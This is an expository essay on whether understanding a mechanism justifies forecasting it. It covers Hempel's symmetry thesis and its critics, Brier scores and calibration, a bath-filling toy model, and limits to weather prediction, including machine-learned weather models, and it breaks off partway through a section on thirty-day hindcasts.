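# Explanation, prediction and expertise: whether understanding how something works justifies forecasts of it

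## What a forecast drawn from a mechanism needs

Explanation and prediction are both aims of science, and philosophers have long argued over how one bears on the other. Astronomers do both well, since they can explain why eclipses happen and predict the next one to the minute. Seismologists know a great deal about why earthquakes happen but cannot predict when the next large one will occur. This difference matters whenever the public asks people who understand how something works to forecast it, as it asks economists about recessions, epidemiologists about outbreaks and, lately, AI researchers about the future of AI.

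Such people usually understand a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how their interactions produce its behavior. A sound forecast has further requirements, and fields differ in how many of them they meet.

### Explanations, forecasts and projections

An explanation answers a question about why or how something happens. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as the ability to work out what would have happened if conditions had been different. A mechanic who understands brakes, for example, can say what a leak in the brake line would do. Predicting what a thing will do is one sign of this ability, but Ylikoski does not equate the two. Some people predict well but cannot state the principles behind their predictions, as science requires.

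A forecast is a claim, with a probability or a range, about what will happen by a stated time. Without these particulars, the claim cannot fail. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, in *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?*, gives the example of predicting an earthquake "tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which will almost certainly come true somewhere in the world and is useless. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, reserves "prediction" for a statement of when, where and how large an earthquake will be, and uses "forecast" for the chance of a quake, usually an aftershock, within a short window. Outside seismology, people mostly use the two words interchangeably.

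A projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its *Glossary*, distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions, such as those about future technology, that may or may not come true. "If emissions follow this path, the planet will warm by two degrees" is a projection. It becomes a forecast only when somebody adds how likely the path is. If emissions take another path, that does not show the projection was wrong.

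Explaining an event after it has happened is easy to confuse with foresight. After a large earthquake, a seismologist can look back through the records, find a smaller quake nearby a few days earlier, and identify it as a foreshock. That account may be true, but the connection is a weak basis for forecasting. USGS puts the chance that a larger earthquake will follow a given one, nearby and within a week, at about 5 percent, so anyone who raised the alarm after every quake would be wrong about 95 percent of the time. The seismologist can use the outcome to pick out the right quake, but a forecaster doesn't yet know the outcome.

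Philosophers of science once widely held that explanation and prediction share the same logical form, a view called the symmetry thesis. Many scientists still act as if a good explanation must predict well. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Shmueli (2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses data to test a causal hypothesis, from predictive modelling, which uses whatever associations help predict new cases. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading journals of information systems, a field that studies how people and firms use computers. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which seven used proper predictive modelling or testing.

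### The seismologist and the weather forecaster

Explanatory expertise is the ability to say correctly why things in a field happen, and predictive expertise is the ability to forecast them better than a simple rule would. Seismologists have a great deal of explanatory expertise. They can describe how friction holds two blocks of crust together for centuries until the blocks slip. But according to the USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and most of the long-term probabilities it publishes come from the average rate of past earthquakes. Someone with a catalogue of those earthquakes and no theory of faults could work out much the same probabilities.

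A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate. The human forecasters beat an operational computer model and did about as well as a linear regression, a simple formula fitted to past data. Accuracy also varied far more between tasks than between forecasters, which suggests that much of their success was due to what they were forecasting. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only where feedback is quick and accurate, and that feedback can be accurate only where the task is predictable. Large earthquakes on a single fault may be centuries apart, so even a gifted seismologist could not practise forecasting them.

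The usual marks of an expert do not separate the ability to explain from the ability to forecast. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva requires experts to have true beliefs, deep understanding and the capacity to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on other experts. A person could meet all three requirements without ever having made a forecast. An expert's own feeling of understanding is not much of a guide either. Ylikoski describes experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of various devices, write out an explanation, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell sharply, and fell further after diagnostic questions. People rated their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives quite accurately, so the problem lay mainly with explanation. Keil tested lay people, and Ylikoski hypothesizes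 that the result extends to scientists. One reason he gives is that scientists, unlike Keil's participants, have no expert answer to check themselves against.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when the day is over. Judging the forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for combining them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, supplied the standard rule while working at the US Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or do not, its modern form is

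Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are double the modern ones.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is b and announces p, her expected score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), where lower is better. Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals b. If she believes the chance is 70 percent and announces 100 percent, she worsens her expected score by 0.09.

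A Brier score means little alone, because some events are easier than others. In a desert, "no rain" every day scores superbly. Forecasters therefore compare their results with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast has to beat. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* gives the two commonest as persistence (same as last time) and climatology (the long-run average). Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than its baseline:

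skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts that only match the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have negative skill, with no lower limit. Brier gave an example of ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. The skill of the real forecasts was therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55.

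A knowledgeable forecaster can easily do worse than the baseline. Suppose a labour historian forecasts strikes at ten ports in a country where dockers strike at about one port in five each year. She knows the grievances at every port, and she gives a 90 percent chance of a strike to each of three ports where the contract is expiring and tempers are short. She gives the other seven 10 percent each. The baseline forecast is 20 percent for every port. Two strikes follow, one at a port she put at 90 percent and one at a port she put at 10 percent.

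| Ports | Her forecast | Her squared errors | Baseline's squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 singled out, strike | 90% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 singled out, no strike | 90% | 1.62 | 0.08 |
| 1 other, strike | 10% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 6 others, no strike | 10% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Average over ten ports | | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Her skill is 1 − 0.25/0.16, or −0.56. Yet she did know something, since dockers struck at one in three of the ports she singled out and only one in seven of the rest. If she had forecast 33 percent for the first group and 14 percent for the second, she would have scored about 0.152, for a skill of roughly 0.05. Her knowledge helped a little, but her confidence hurt her score a good deal more. Ten ports are too few, though, to show whether she is a bad forecaster or was just unlucky.

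The historian lacked calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster says 30 percent, the event happens about 30 percent of the time. Weather forecasters had to learn calibration. In 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80 percent or more. A generation later Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Calibration is not enough for skill, though, because someone who forecasts the long-run average every day is well calibrated but has no skill.

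### A bath filling from a tap

A bath holds 200 litres to the rim. It has 80 litres in it, the plug is in, and the tap runs at 12 litres a minute. The time until it overflows is

(200 − 80) ÷ 12 = 10 minutes.

The calculation works because six requirements are met. The forecaster knows the rules and parameters, she has measured the present state, and her errors grow slowly enough that the answer is still usable. The rules stay the same when people respond to the forecast, nothing outside the system interferes, and she uses her information consistently. Any of these requirements can fail even if she understands baths as well as before.

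Suppose she cannot measure the flow and knows only that such taps deliver between 8 and 16 litres a minute. She can still give an honest forecast, but only that the bath will overflow in seven and a half to fifteen minutes.

Suppose someone who understands hydraulics knows how fast a bath is filling, but a screen hides the water. If the bath might already contain anywhere from 20 to 180 litres, it could overflow in anything from under two minutes to fifteen. She could narrow that range by looking over the screen, but not by learning more hydraulics.

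Some mechanisms make small measurement errors grow. In an ordinary bath, misreading the level by a litre shifts the forecast by five seconds, and the error stays at one litre however long the tap runs. But a faulty valve could add water when the level is above the 80-litre mark and let water out when it is below, so that any departure from the mark doubles every minute. The level would stay constant at exactly 80 litres, but the bath would overflow in just under seven minutes if it started with one litre more, or empty in a little over six if it started with one litre less. Measuring the level ten times more finely would extend the useful forecast by only about three minutes. The IPCC's glossary describes the same problem in climate prediction, where errors in the starting conditions grow and limit how long a forecast stays useful.

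Suppose the forecaster then calls out "ten minutes" and the bather turns off the tap. Her forecast was sound until he heard it. To do better, she would need to understand the bather as well as the bath, including how he responds to a warning. Not every system reacts to a forecast. The USGS describes a forecast in China, several decades ago, that led many people to sleep outdoors and so survive the earthquake that followed. Their response did not affect the earthquake, but it would have made a forecast of the number of deaths wrong.

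An open drain can make the forecast wrong even when the forecaster understands the hydraulics, because she may leave it out of the calculation. If it removes 5 litres a minute, the overflow comes after seventeen minutes instead of ten; if it removes 12, the overflow never comes. An overlooked drain is more dangerous than the screen, because a forecaster who cannot see the water knows what she is missing and can widen her range, while one who has never thought of the drain will forecast ten minutes with full confidence.

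Finally, she may have every figure and still forget to subtract the water already in the bath, which gives nearly seventeen minutes. Or she may get ten minutes on Monday and fourteen on Tuesday from identical readings. People are inconsistent in this way more often than they suppose. *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) reports that simple statistical rules match human experts on a very wide range of prediction problems and typically beat them. One advantage of a fixed rule is that it always gives the same answer for the same figures.

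A forecaster can also bypass the mechanism. A lodger who has never thought about flow rates may have noticed that the bath overflows ten minutes after her neighbour turns on the tap each evening, and she can extend that regularity to tonight, much as astronomers forecast the planets before they could say what moved them. She may even beat the person who understands the plumbing. Shmueli explains how, by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

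expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong model, and estimation variance is the error from fitting a model to limited data. Suppose the plumber's model is correct, but he fits it to a few rough measurements, so its forecasts have a standard deviation of four minutes and a variance of 16. The lodger always says "ten minutes", which is off by two minutes on average, for a squared bias of 4. The noise is the same for both, so the lodger's wrong model has the lower expected squared error.

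The lodger's rule gives the better forecast until the landlord fits a new tap. She then has no way to tell that her rule no longer holds, while the plumber knows at once that the time will change and in which direction. Understanding gives the plumber this advantage, along with the knowledge of which quantities to measure. But it does not tell the plumber tonight's water level, how the bather will react or whether a drain is open. For any field whose experts offer forecasts, the question is therefore which of the six requirements their understanding meets, and whether anything else meets the rest.

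## Whether explanation and prediction have the same logical form

If the symmetry thesis were right, a complete explanation of an event would have been enough to predict it, if somebody had known it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) gave the thesis its standard form. Philosophers published little criticism of it for a decade, but around 1958 they began looking for exceptions and found several.

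### Laws, conditions and the event

Hempel and Oppenheim begin with someone plunging a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the column climbs. Some of the statements in this account describe particular conditions, such as the water being hot and the tube being glass. The others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise:

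C₁, C₂, … Cₖ (particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, … Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the event)

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". An adequate explanation must meet four conditions. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must depend on at least one general law. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true.

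None of these conditions concerns when someone gives the argument. Someone who supplies the laws and conditions after E has happened is explaining it, and someone who derives E from them beforehand is predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had it been given in time. They knew that most everyday explanations fall short of this, and they counted such explanations as incomplete. For example, a driver may say that his car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

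Nicholas Rescher objected in 1958 that the thesis assumes a particular kind of universe, since some laws might allow inferences in only one direction in time. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, replied with a toy world in which a screen changes colour every second. Green always follows blue, yellow always follows green or red, and red always follows yellow. If the screen is yellow now, all its later colours are certain, but the previous colour could have been green or red. Explaining the yellow requires knowing an earlier colour, such as blue two seconds ago. The argument from that blue to the present yellow is the same one a forecaster would have used two seconds ago. Hempel thought Rescher had confused explaining an event with inferring earlier events from it.

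The thesis combines the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction with the claim that every adequate prediction could have been an explanation. Either claim could be false while the other is true. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon credits Hempel with separating them.

### Explanations that would have made poor predictions

It is almost trivially true that a deductive explanation could have been a prediction. As Salmon points out, this amounts to saying that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises. The claim is harder to defend for explanations that do not make the event certain.

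The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the best-known case in a 1959 article, *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory*. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people whose syphilis has gone untreated through its earlier stages can develop it, so untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But only about 25 percent of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who had to predict whether any one of them would develop it should have said no.

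Three years later Hempel extended his model to statistical explanations. His main example was a patient who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection because he took penicillin, which clears up most such infections. The premises no longer have to entail the event, but they must make it highly probable. Untreated syphilis does not make paresis highly probable, and Salmon considers this a telling objection to the extended thesis. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, lists the demand for high probability among the main problems with Hempel's account, because people seem to have good explanations of improbable events.

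Hempel could defend his position by appealing to his principle, stated in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), that any adequate answer to why something happened must also give grounds for believing that it did. Untreated syphilis is a poor ground for believing that someone has paresis, since only a quarter of untreated patients develop it. By Hempel's standard, syphilis is therefore only part of an explanation, and the rest is whatever distinguishes those patients from the others. This defence implies that doctors have not explained a case of paresis when they attribute it to syphilis, although nearly everyone thinks they have.

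The paresis counterexample is also weaker when forecasts are stated as probabilities. Suppose 40 of a town's 1,000 people have latent untreated syphilis, and 10 of those 40 develop paresis. A forecaster who knows only the overall rate gives everyone a 1 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.0099. A forecaster who knows the cause gives the 40 a 25 percent chance and everyone else zero, for a Brier score of 0.0075 and a skill score of about 0.24 relative to the first forecast. She can't say which 10 people will develop paresis, or that any particular person probably will, but her explanation still supports a better forecast of risk than the overall rate does.

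In the same article Scriven argued that evolutionary biology can explain what has evolved but cannot predict what will. Suppose a river floods a plain and only the animals that can swim survive. A biologist can explain afterwards which species are left. To predict this outcome, she would have needed to know that the flood was coming, and evolutionary theory does not predict floods. *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology* (Grünbaum 1962) notes that the environmental changes Scriven cited all come from outside the system, which is why they make survival unpredictable.

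Another of Scriven's cases was a bridge that collapses because of metal fatigue in a beam. Engineers may have no good evidence of the fatigue except the collapse itself, so they could not have used the fatigue to predict the collapse. Hempel answered that the thesis is conditional. If the engineers had known about the fatigue in time, they could have predicted the collapse, and the fact that they did not know does not make this conditional false.

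Grünbaum made the general point by distinguishing between what people can infer and what they can assert. The date does not affect whether some premises imply that a bridge will fall, but it does affect whether anyone is in a position to assert those premises, because past events leave traces such as wreckage and scars, while future events, with few exceptions, do not. He argued that the critics had found a real asymmetry in what people can assert and had mistaken it for an asymmetry in what premises imply.

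With this distinction the claim about logic holds, but it gives little help to a forecaster, who has to assert her premises before the event. Hempel pointed out that even an astronomer deducing where Mars will be in a year needs more than the laws of motion and the present positions of the planets. She also has to assume that nothing unexpected, such as a comet, will disturb Mars in the meantime, whereas an astronomer explaining where Mars was last year can check whether a comet came. Assuming that nothing unexpected will interfere is safe for Mars but much less safe for animals on a flood plain.

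### Predictions that explain nothing

When the reading on a barometer drops sharply, a storm usually follows. If one always did, that law and the reading would together entail the storm, and the argument would fit the deductive-nomological model. But the reading would not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Salmon gives the tides as a second example. Long before Newton, sailors could predict them from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the moon mattered.

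The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows the same problem more clearly. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, an 80-foot pole casts an 80-foot shadow. Because light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the position of the sun, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. We can just as validly deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the position of the sun, but this doesn't explain why the pole is 80 feet high, which is due to the choice of whoever put it up. The two deductions have the same logical form and use the same law, so something other than logical form must determine which one is an explanation. The obvious candidate is the direction of causation.

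Hempel discussed a version of the pole example that uses the angle at which an observer on the ground sees the pole. He considered the suggestion that the pole explains the angle because people can change the angle by changing the pole, but not the other way round. He rejected it, arguing that if the observer stays where she is, any change in the angle is also a change in the pole. He concluded that ordinary usage offers no clear rule for which deductions explain.

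Hempel gave up on this suggestion too early. His objection works only because he holds everything except the pole fixed, which leaves no other way to alter the angle. The shadow illustrates what happens when other things can change. Sawing ten feet off the pole shortens the shadow, but so does shining a lamp on the shadow's far end, which leaves the pole as it was. Someone who understands the pole and its shadow knows both of these things, and this is the knowledge that counts on Ylikoski's account of understanding.

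In response to the barometer example, Grünbaum held that predictions from mere indicators do not show that predictive arguments as such give less understanding than explanations after the event. An argument from the barometer is no more enlightening the day after the storm than the day before. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that a barometer can support an excellent prediction without supporting any explanation.

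Hempel gradually weakened his position. In 1962 he accepted that past figures can support sound predictions of next month's male births, marriages or traffic deaths in the United States without explaining any of them. He attributed this to the absence of laws, since the forecaster reasons directly from observed cases to new ones. In Salmon's example, someone who has eaten several tasteless figs from a tree can similarly warn a friend not to bother with the next one. By 1965, Salmon reports, Hempel regarded it as an open question whether every prediction could be an explanation. The barometer and tides examples seem enough to show that some predictions could not.

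### When the true model forecasts worse

Hempel and Oppenheim imagined an explainer who has true laws in full. Scientists more often know which causes matter and have to estimate from data how much each one matters. In that position, the true model may forecast worse than a model that leaves out a real cause. This follows from the division of expected error into noise, bias and estimation variance in Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?*

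Suppose that wheat yields depend on rainfall and soil nitrogen:

yield = b₁ × rainfall + b₂ × nitrogen + noise

To keep the algebra short, measure all three as departures from known averages, with rainfall and nitrogen in units of their standard deviations. The noise has variance σ², and the correlation between rainfall and nitrogen is r. An agronomist estimates b₁ and b₂ by least squares from n fields, and then forecasts yields on new fields with the same mix of rainfall and nitrogen. On average, each coefficient that she has to estimate adds σ²/n to her expected squared error. The true model has two coefficients:

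true model's error = σ² + 2σ²/n

If she leaves out nitrogen, she has only one coefficient to estimate, but her model is now biased. Rainfall can stand in for nitrogen to the extent that the two go together, so the bias adds only the part of nitrogen's effect that rainfall cannot capture:

shorter model's error = σ² + σ²/n + b₂²(1 − r²)

The shorter model therefore forecasts better whenever

b₂²(1 − r²) < σ²/n.

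The inequality contains the conditions Shmueli lists. Leaving out a true cause helps prediction when the data are noisy, the cause has a weak effect, it is closely correlated with causes that stay in the model, or there are few observations.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare, b₂ is 0.2 and r is 0.6, leaving out nitrogen adds 0.04 × 0.64, or 0.0256, to the expected squared error, however many fields there are. It also removes some error, but that amount shrinks as the number of fields grows.

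| Fields in the data | Error of the true model | Error without nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.076 |
| 40 | 1.050 | 1.051 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.031 |

With 39 fields or fewer, the agronomist forecasts better if she ignores a cause she knows is real. If the noise had twice the standard deviation, this would be true with up to 156 fields. The gain is small here, about 2 percent with 20 fields, but a model with a dozen weak causes would add estimation error for each one.

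The shorter model would still be a bad guide to action. Because wetter fields also tend to have more nitrogen, its coefficient for rainfall includes some of nitrogen's effect. If the true value of b₁ is 0.5, the shorter model's estimate will average 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.62. A farmer who used that estimate to decide whether to irrigate would overestimate the extra wheat by about a quarter, and she would learn nothing about fertiliser. This is not strictly a counterexample to the 1948 thesis, which concerns explanations whose premises are complete and true, but most forecasters don't have such premises.

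### Explanations as a source of new predictions

Most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas accepts that they were right to do so but argues that they went too far, because they also stopped asking how explanation and prediction are related. Hempel's own work shows the shift. When he reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he deleted a paragraph that traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force".

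Douglas thinks the thesis was too strict because it required an explanation to predict the very event it explains. She requires only that an explanation lead to further predictions that scientists can use to test it. For example, a forecaster who explains rain by low pressure might predict rain whenever the pressure is low, find that it sometimes stays dry, and learn to take moisture and temperature into account as well. Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had deduced from Newton's laws because of another planet, Neptune, while Mercury's departure from its predicted path required a change to the laws themselves. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots leads to no predictions that survive a test, which Douglas thinks makes it unscientific.

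Testing matters because the feeling of understanding something is unreliable. Douglas cites Trout's argument that overconfidence and hindsight alone can produce this feeling. People making a new prediction don't yet know the outcome, so they can't fit their explanation to it. Douglas also adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that successful predictions are stronger evidence for a theory than explanations of known facts, since a scientist can fudge a theory to accommodate facts she already has.

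Douglas uses her account against Scriven. She points out that evolutionary theory allows many predictions, such as which fossils will turn up in rocks of a given age, how similar the genes of two species will be, and that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. But she counts as a prediction any claim about something the predictor does not yet know, even something in the distant past. A palaeontologist could make such predictions successfully and still have no idea what will evolve next, which was the task Scriven had in mind. Biologists have since tried to forecast evolution directly, with mixed results. Douglas's test is a good way to find out whether an explanation is sound, but passing it does not show that the people who hold the explanation can say what will happen by a stated time.

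In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher considered fields such as economics and politics, where strict deductions are rare because most generalizations have exceptions that nobody can list in full. They argued that predictions in these fields can rest on weaker grounds than explanations, because a forecaster only has to judge one outcome more credible than the alternatives. They therefore saw a legitimate place for the judgement of experts, who draw on background knowledge that they could not write out as premises. Besides knowledge of the field, they wanted experts to have a record of successful predictions, and they wanted to compare that record with what a layman could achieve, since anyone can forecast the weather where it hardly ever changes.

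## Weather: how growing errors limit a forecast from known equations

Weather forecasters come closer than most scientists to having the premises that Hempel and Oppenheim required. They know the laws of motion and heat that govern the air, they measure the atmosphere continuously, and their forecasts do not change the weather. But nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months from now, because errors in the forecast do not grow slowly enough, as with the faulty valve in the bath.

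### From observations to a scored forecast

A numerical weather forecast starts with readings from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. These readings leave large gaps, and every instrument has errors. Forecasters therefore estimate the current state of the atmosphere by taking their previous forecast for the present hour and correcting it with the new readings. Meteorologists call this data assimilation.

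Suppose the previous forecast for a town was 12 degrees, with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer there reads 10 degrees, with an error variance of 1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

(12/4 + 10/1) ÷ (1/4 + 1/1) = 10.4 degrees.

If the two errors are independent, this estimate has an error variance of 0.8, smaller than that of either figure alone. Forecasting centres do the same for the whole globe at once, and look for a starting state that fits the readings over several hours rather than at a single moment.

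A computer then uses the equations to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this on a grid with points about 9 km apart. Individual clouds are too small for this grid to represent, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect on the larger flow. Both the starting state and these formulas are uncertain, so the centre runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in both. If 15 out of 50 runs give rain, a forecaster can start from a 30 percent probability of rain.

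Forecasters score forecasts of the large-scale flow with the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from the seasonal average with those that occurred. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, track how many days into the forecast this correlation falls to 80 percent for the height at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Researchers conventionally treat 60 percent as the end of useful skill.

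### How error growth sets a horizon

Suppose that the error in the starting state is e₀ and that errors double every T days. After t days the error is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T).

The error cannot grow forever. Its ceiling, E, is the error of a forecaster who picks a past day at random from the same season. The forecast becomes useless when e(t) reaches E, which happens after

H = T × log₂(E/e₀) days.

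If better instruments halve e₀, the horizon becomes T × log₂(2E/e₀), which is H + T, so each halving of the initial error adds exactly one doubling time. With a doubling time of two days and an initial error of one thirty-second of the ceiling, the horizon is ten days. Halving the error extends it to twelve days, and halving it again to fourteen. Reaching twenty days would require an initial error 32 times smaller than the original. Instruments that accurate would be expensive, but a good enough measurement could extend the horizon to any given day.

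In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than a system whose errors have a single doubling time. Errors in small features, such as thunderclouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, such as depressions and ridges. The errors in small features then cause errors in slightly larger ones, which affect still larger features in turn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, and that each smaller step takes half as long as the one above it.

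| Smallest features with errors at the start | Days until features 1,000 km across are wrong |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 5 |
| 250 km | 7.5 |
| 125 km | 8.75 |
| 62.5 km | 9.4 |
| about 1 km | just under 10 |

Each improvement in the observations extends the forecast by half as much as the last, so the total can never exceed 5 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or ten days. Even instruments a metre apart would not make it possible to forecast day eleven. There would still be a limit if the extensions shrank by a different constant factor, because any such series has a finite sum.

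People often use "butterfly effect" for both kinds of growth. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, follow other meteorologists in calling only Lorenz's 1969 version the "real" butterfly effect. A system with a single doubling time is still chaotic, because small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, but its forecast horizon is not finite in the same way.

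### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the rule that weather forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Others extrapolated the limit from that figure. At that rate, errors double 2.8 times in two weeks, growing about sevenfold. The original estimate therefore assumed a constant doubling time, taken from a model that was primitive even by the standards of the next decade. People often credit the rule to Lorenz, but his 1969 model was also a poor source for a number because it left out some of the main processes that create and damp weather systems, as he later acknowledged.

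Better models have changed the estimated limit on useful forecasts less than one might expect. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that reducing initial errors to a tenth of their current size would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments with models detailed enough to represent large clouds, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts cancels some of the random error, and one study found skill in such averages out to about 23 days.

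All these figures are for large-scale flow. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, points out that other quantities have their own limits. Once a tropical cyclone has reached its peak, forecasters can predict its intensity only one to three days ahead. They can predict rain from clusters of storms a day or two ahead.

### A day per decade

By a common rule of thumb, forecasters gain about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast now is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. The gain is hard to see from one year to the next. Haiden and colleagues found no clear recent improvement in the number of days until the anomaly correlation falls to 80 percent, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others. But the typical error of the six-day forecast fell to a record low in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere the persistence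 baseline also improved, which suggests the weather there had become a little easier to forecast. In the northern hemisphere the forecast improved even though persistence got worse.

ECMWF's model upgrade in November 2024 improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. It cut the number of large errors in temperature and wind near the ground by about 10 percent, but improved rain forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 percent. The benefit was greatest at short range. Haiden and colleagues report that the ensemble's score for winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere improved by 11 percent one day ahead and by 2 percent ten days ahead.

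The forecasts improved because the upgrade gave them a more accurate starting state, a better model and a more realistic range of outcomes. The centre began using temperature readings from weather stations, by day and by night, to estimate the starting state, and it used a finer grid to work out how uncertain that state was. It improved the model's treatment of cities, vegetation and soil. It also changed how the ensemble represents uncertainty in the approximate formulas. The upgrade did not slow the growth of errors, which Haiden and colleagues describe as very similar before and after.

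Some of the work was trial and error. For example, after the other changes, the centre scaled down its estimates of the previous forecast's errors by 16 percent because that gave the best compromise between several tests. The next upgrade, in May 2026, introduced a new ocean and sea-ice model and a method that links ocean and atmosphere more closely when estimating the starting state, as Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling describe in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*.

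### Forecasting without the equations

An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers a computer tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. ECMWF runs one called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues first trained it on global weather from 1979 to 2022 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Given the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, the network calculates the state six hours from now. Feeding its outputs back in extends the forecast. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single chip.

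These forecasts are better than those from the equations in most respects. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based model's for most variables, out to 15 days. AIFS can forecast rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. It also locates tropical cyclones better, although it tends to underestimate their strength.

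Neural networks can forecast the weather after training on about forty years of past weather, though meteorologists had good reasons to think that learning from the past would not work. The obvious method was to find a past day that looked like today and forecast whatever followed it. But the atmosphere can be in so many states that close matches almost never occur, and a 1994 estimate found that the method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several reasons why networks need far less. One is that a network does not have to match the whole globe, because it can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another.

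Forecasters still need the equations, though, even with AI models. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that the best networks learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. Most networks also get their starting state from such a model. And they can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which by definition have no counterpart in the training data.

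### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

AI models also reduced the computing needed to test how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. Vonich and Hakim tested this with GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the starting state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly to reduce the error and ran the forecast again, repeating the process hundreds of times. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

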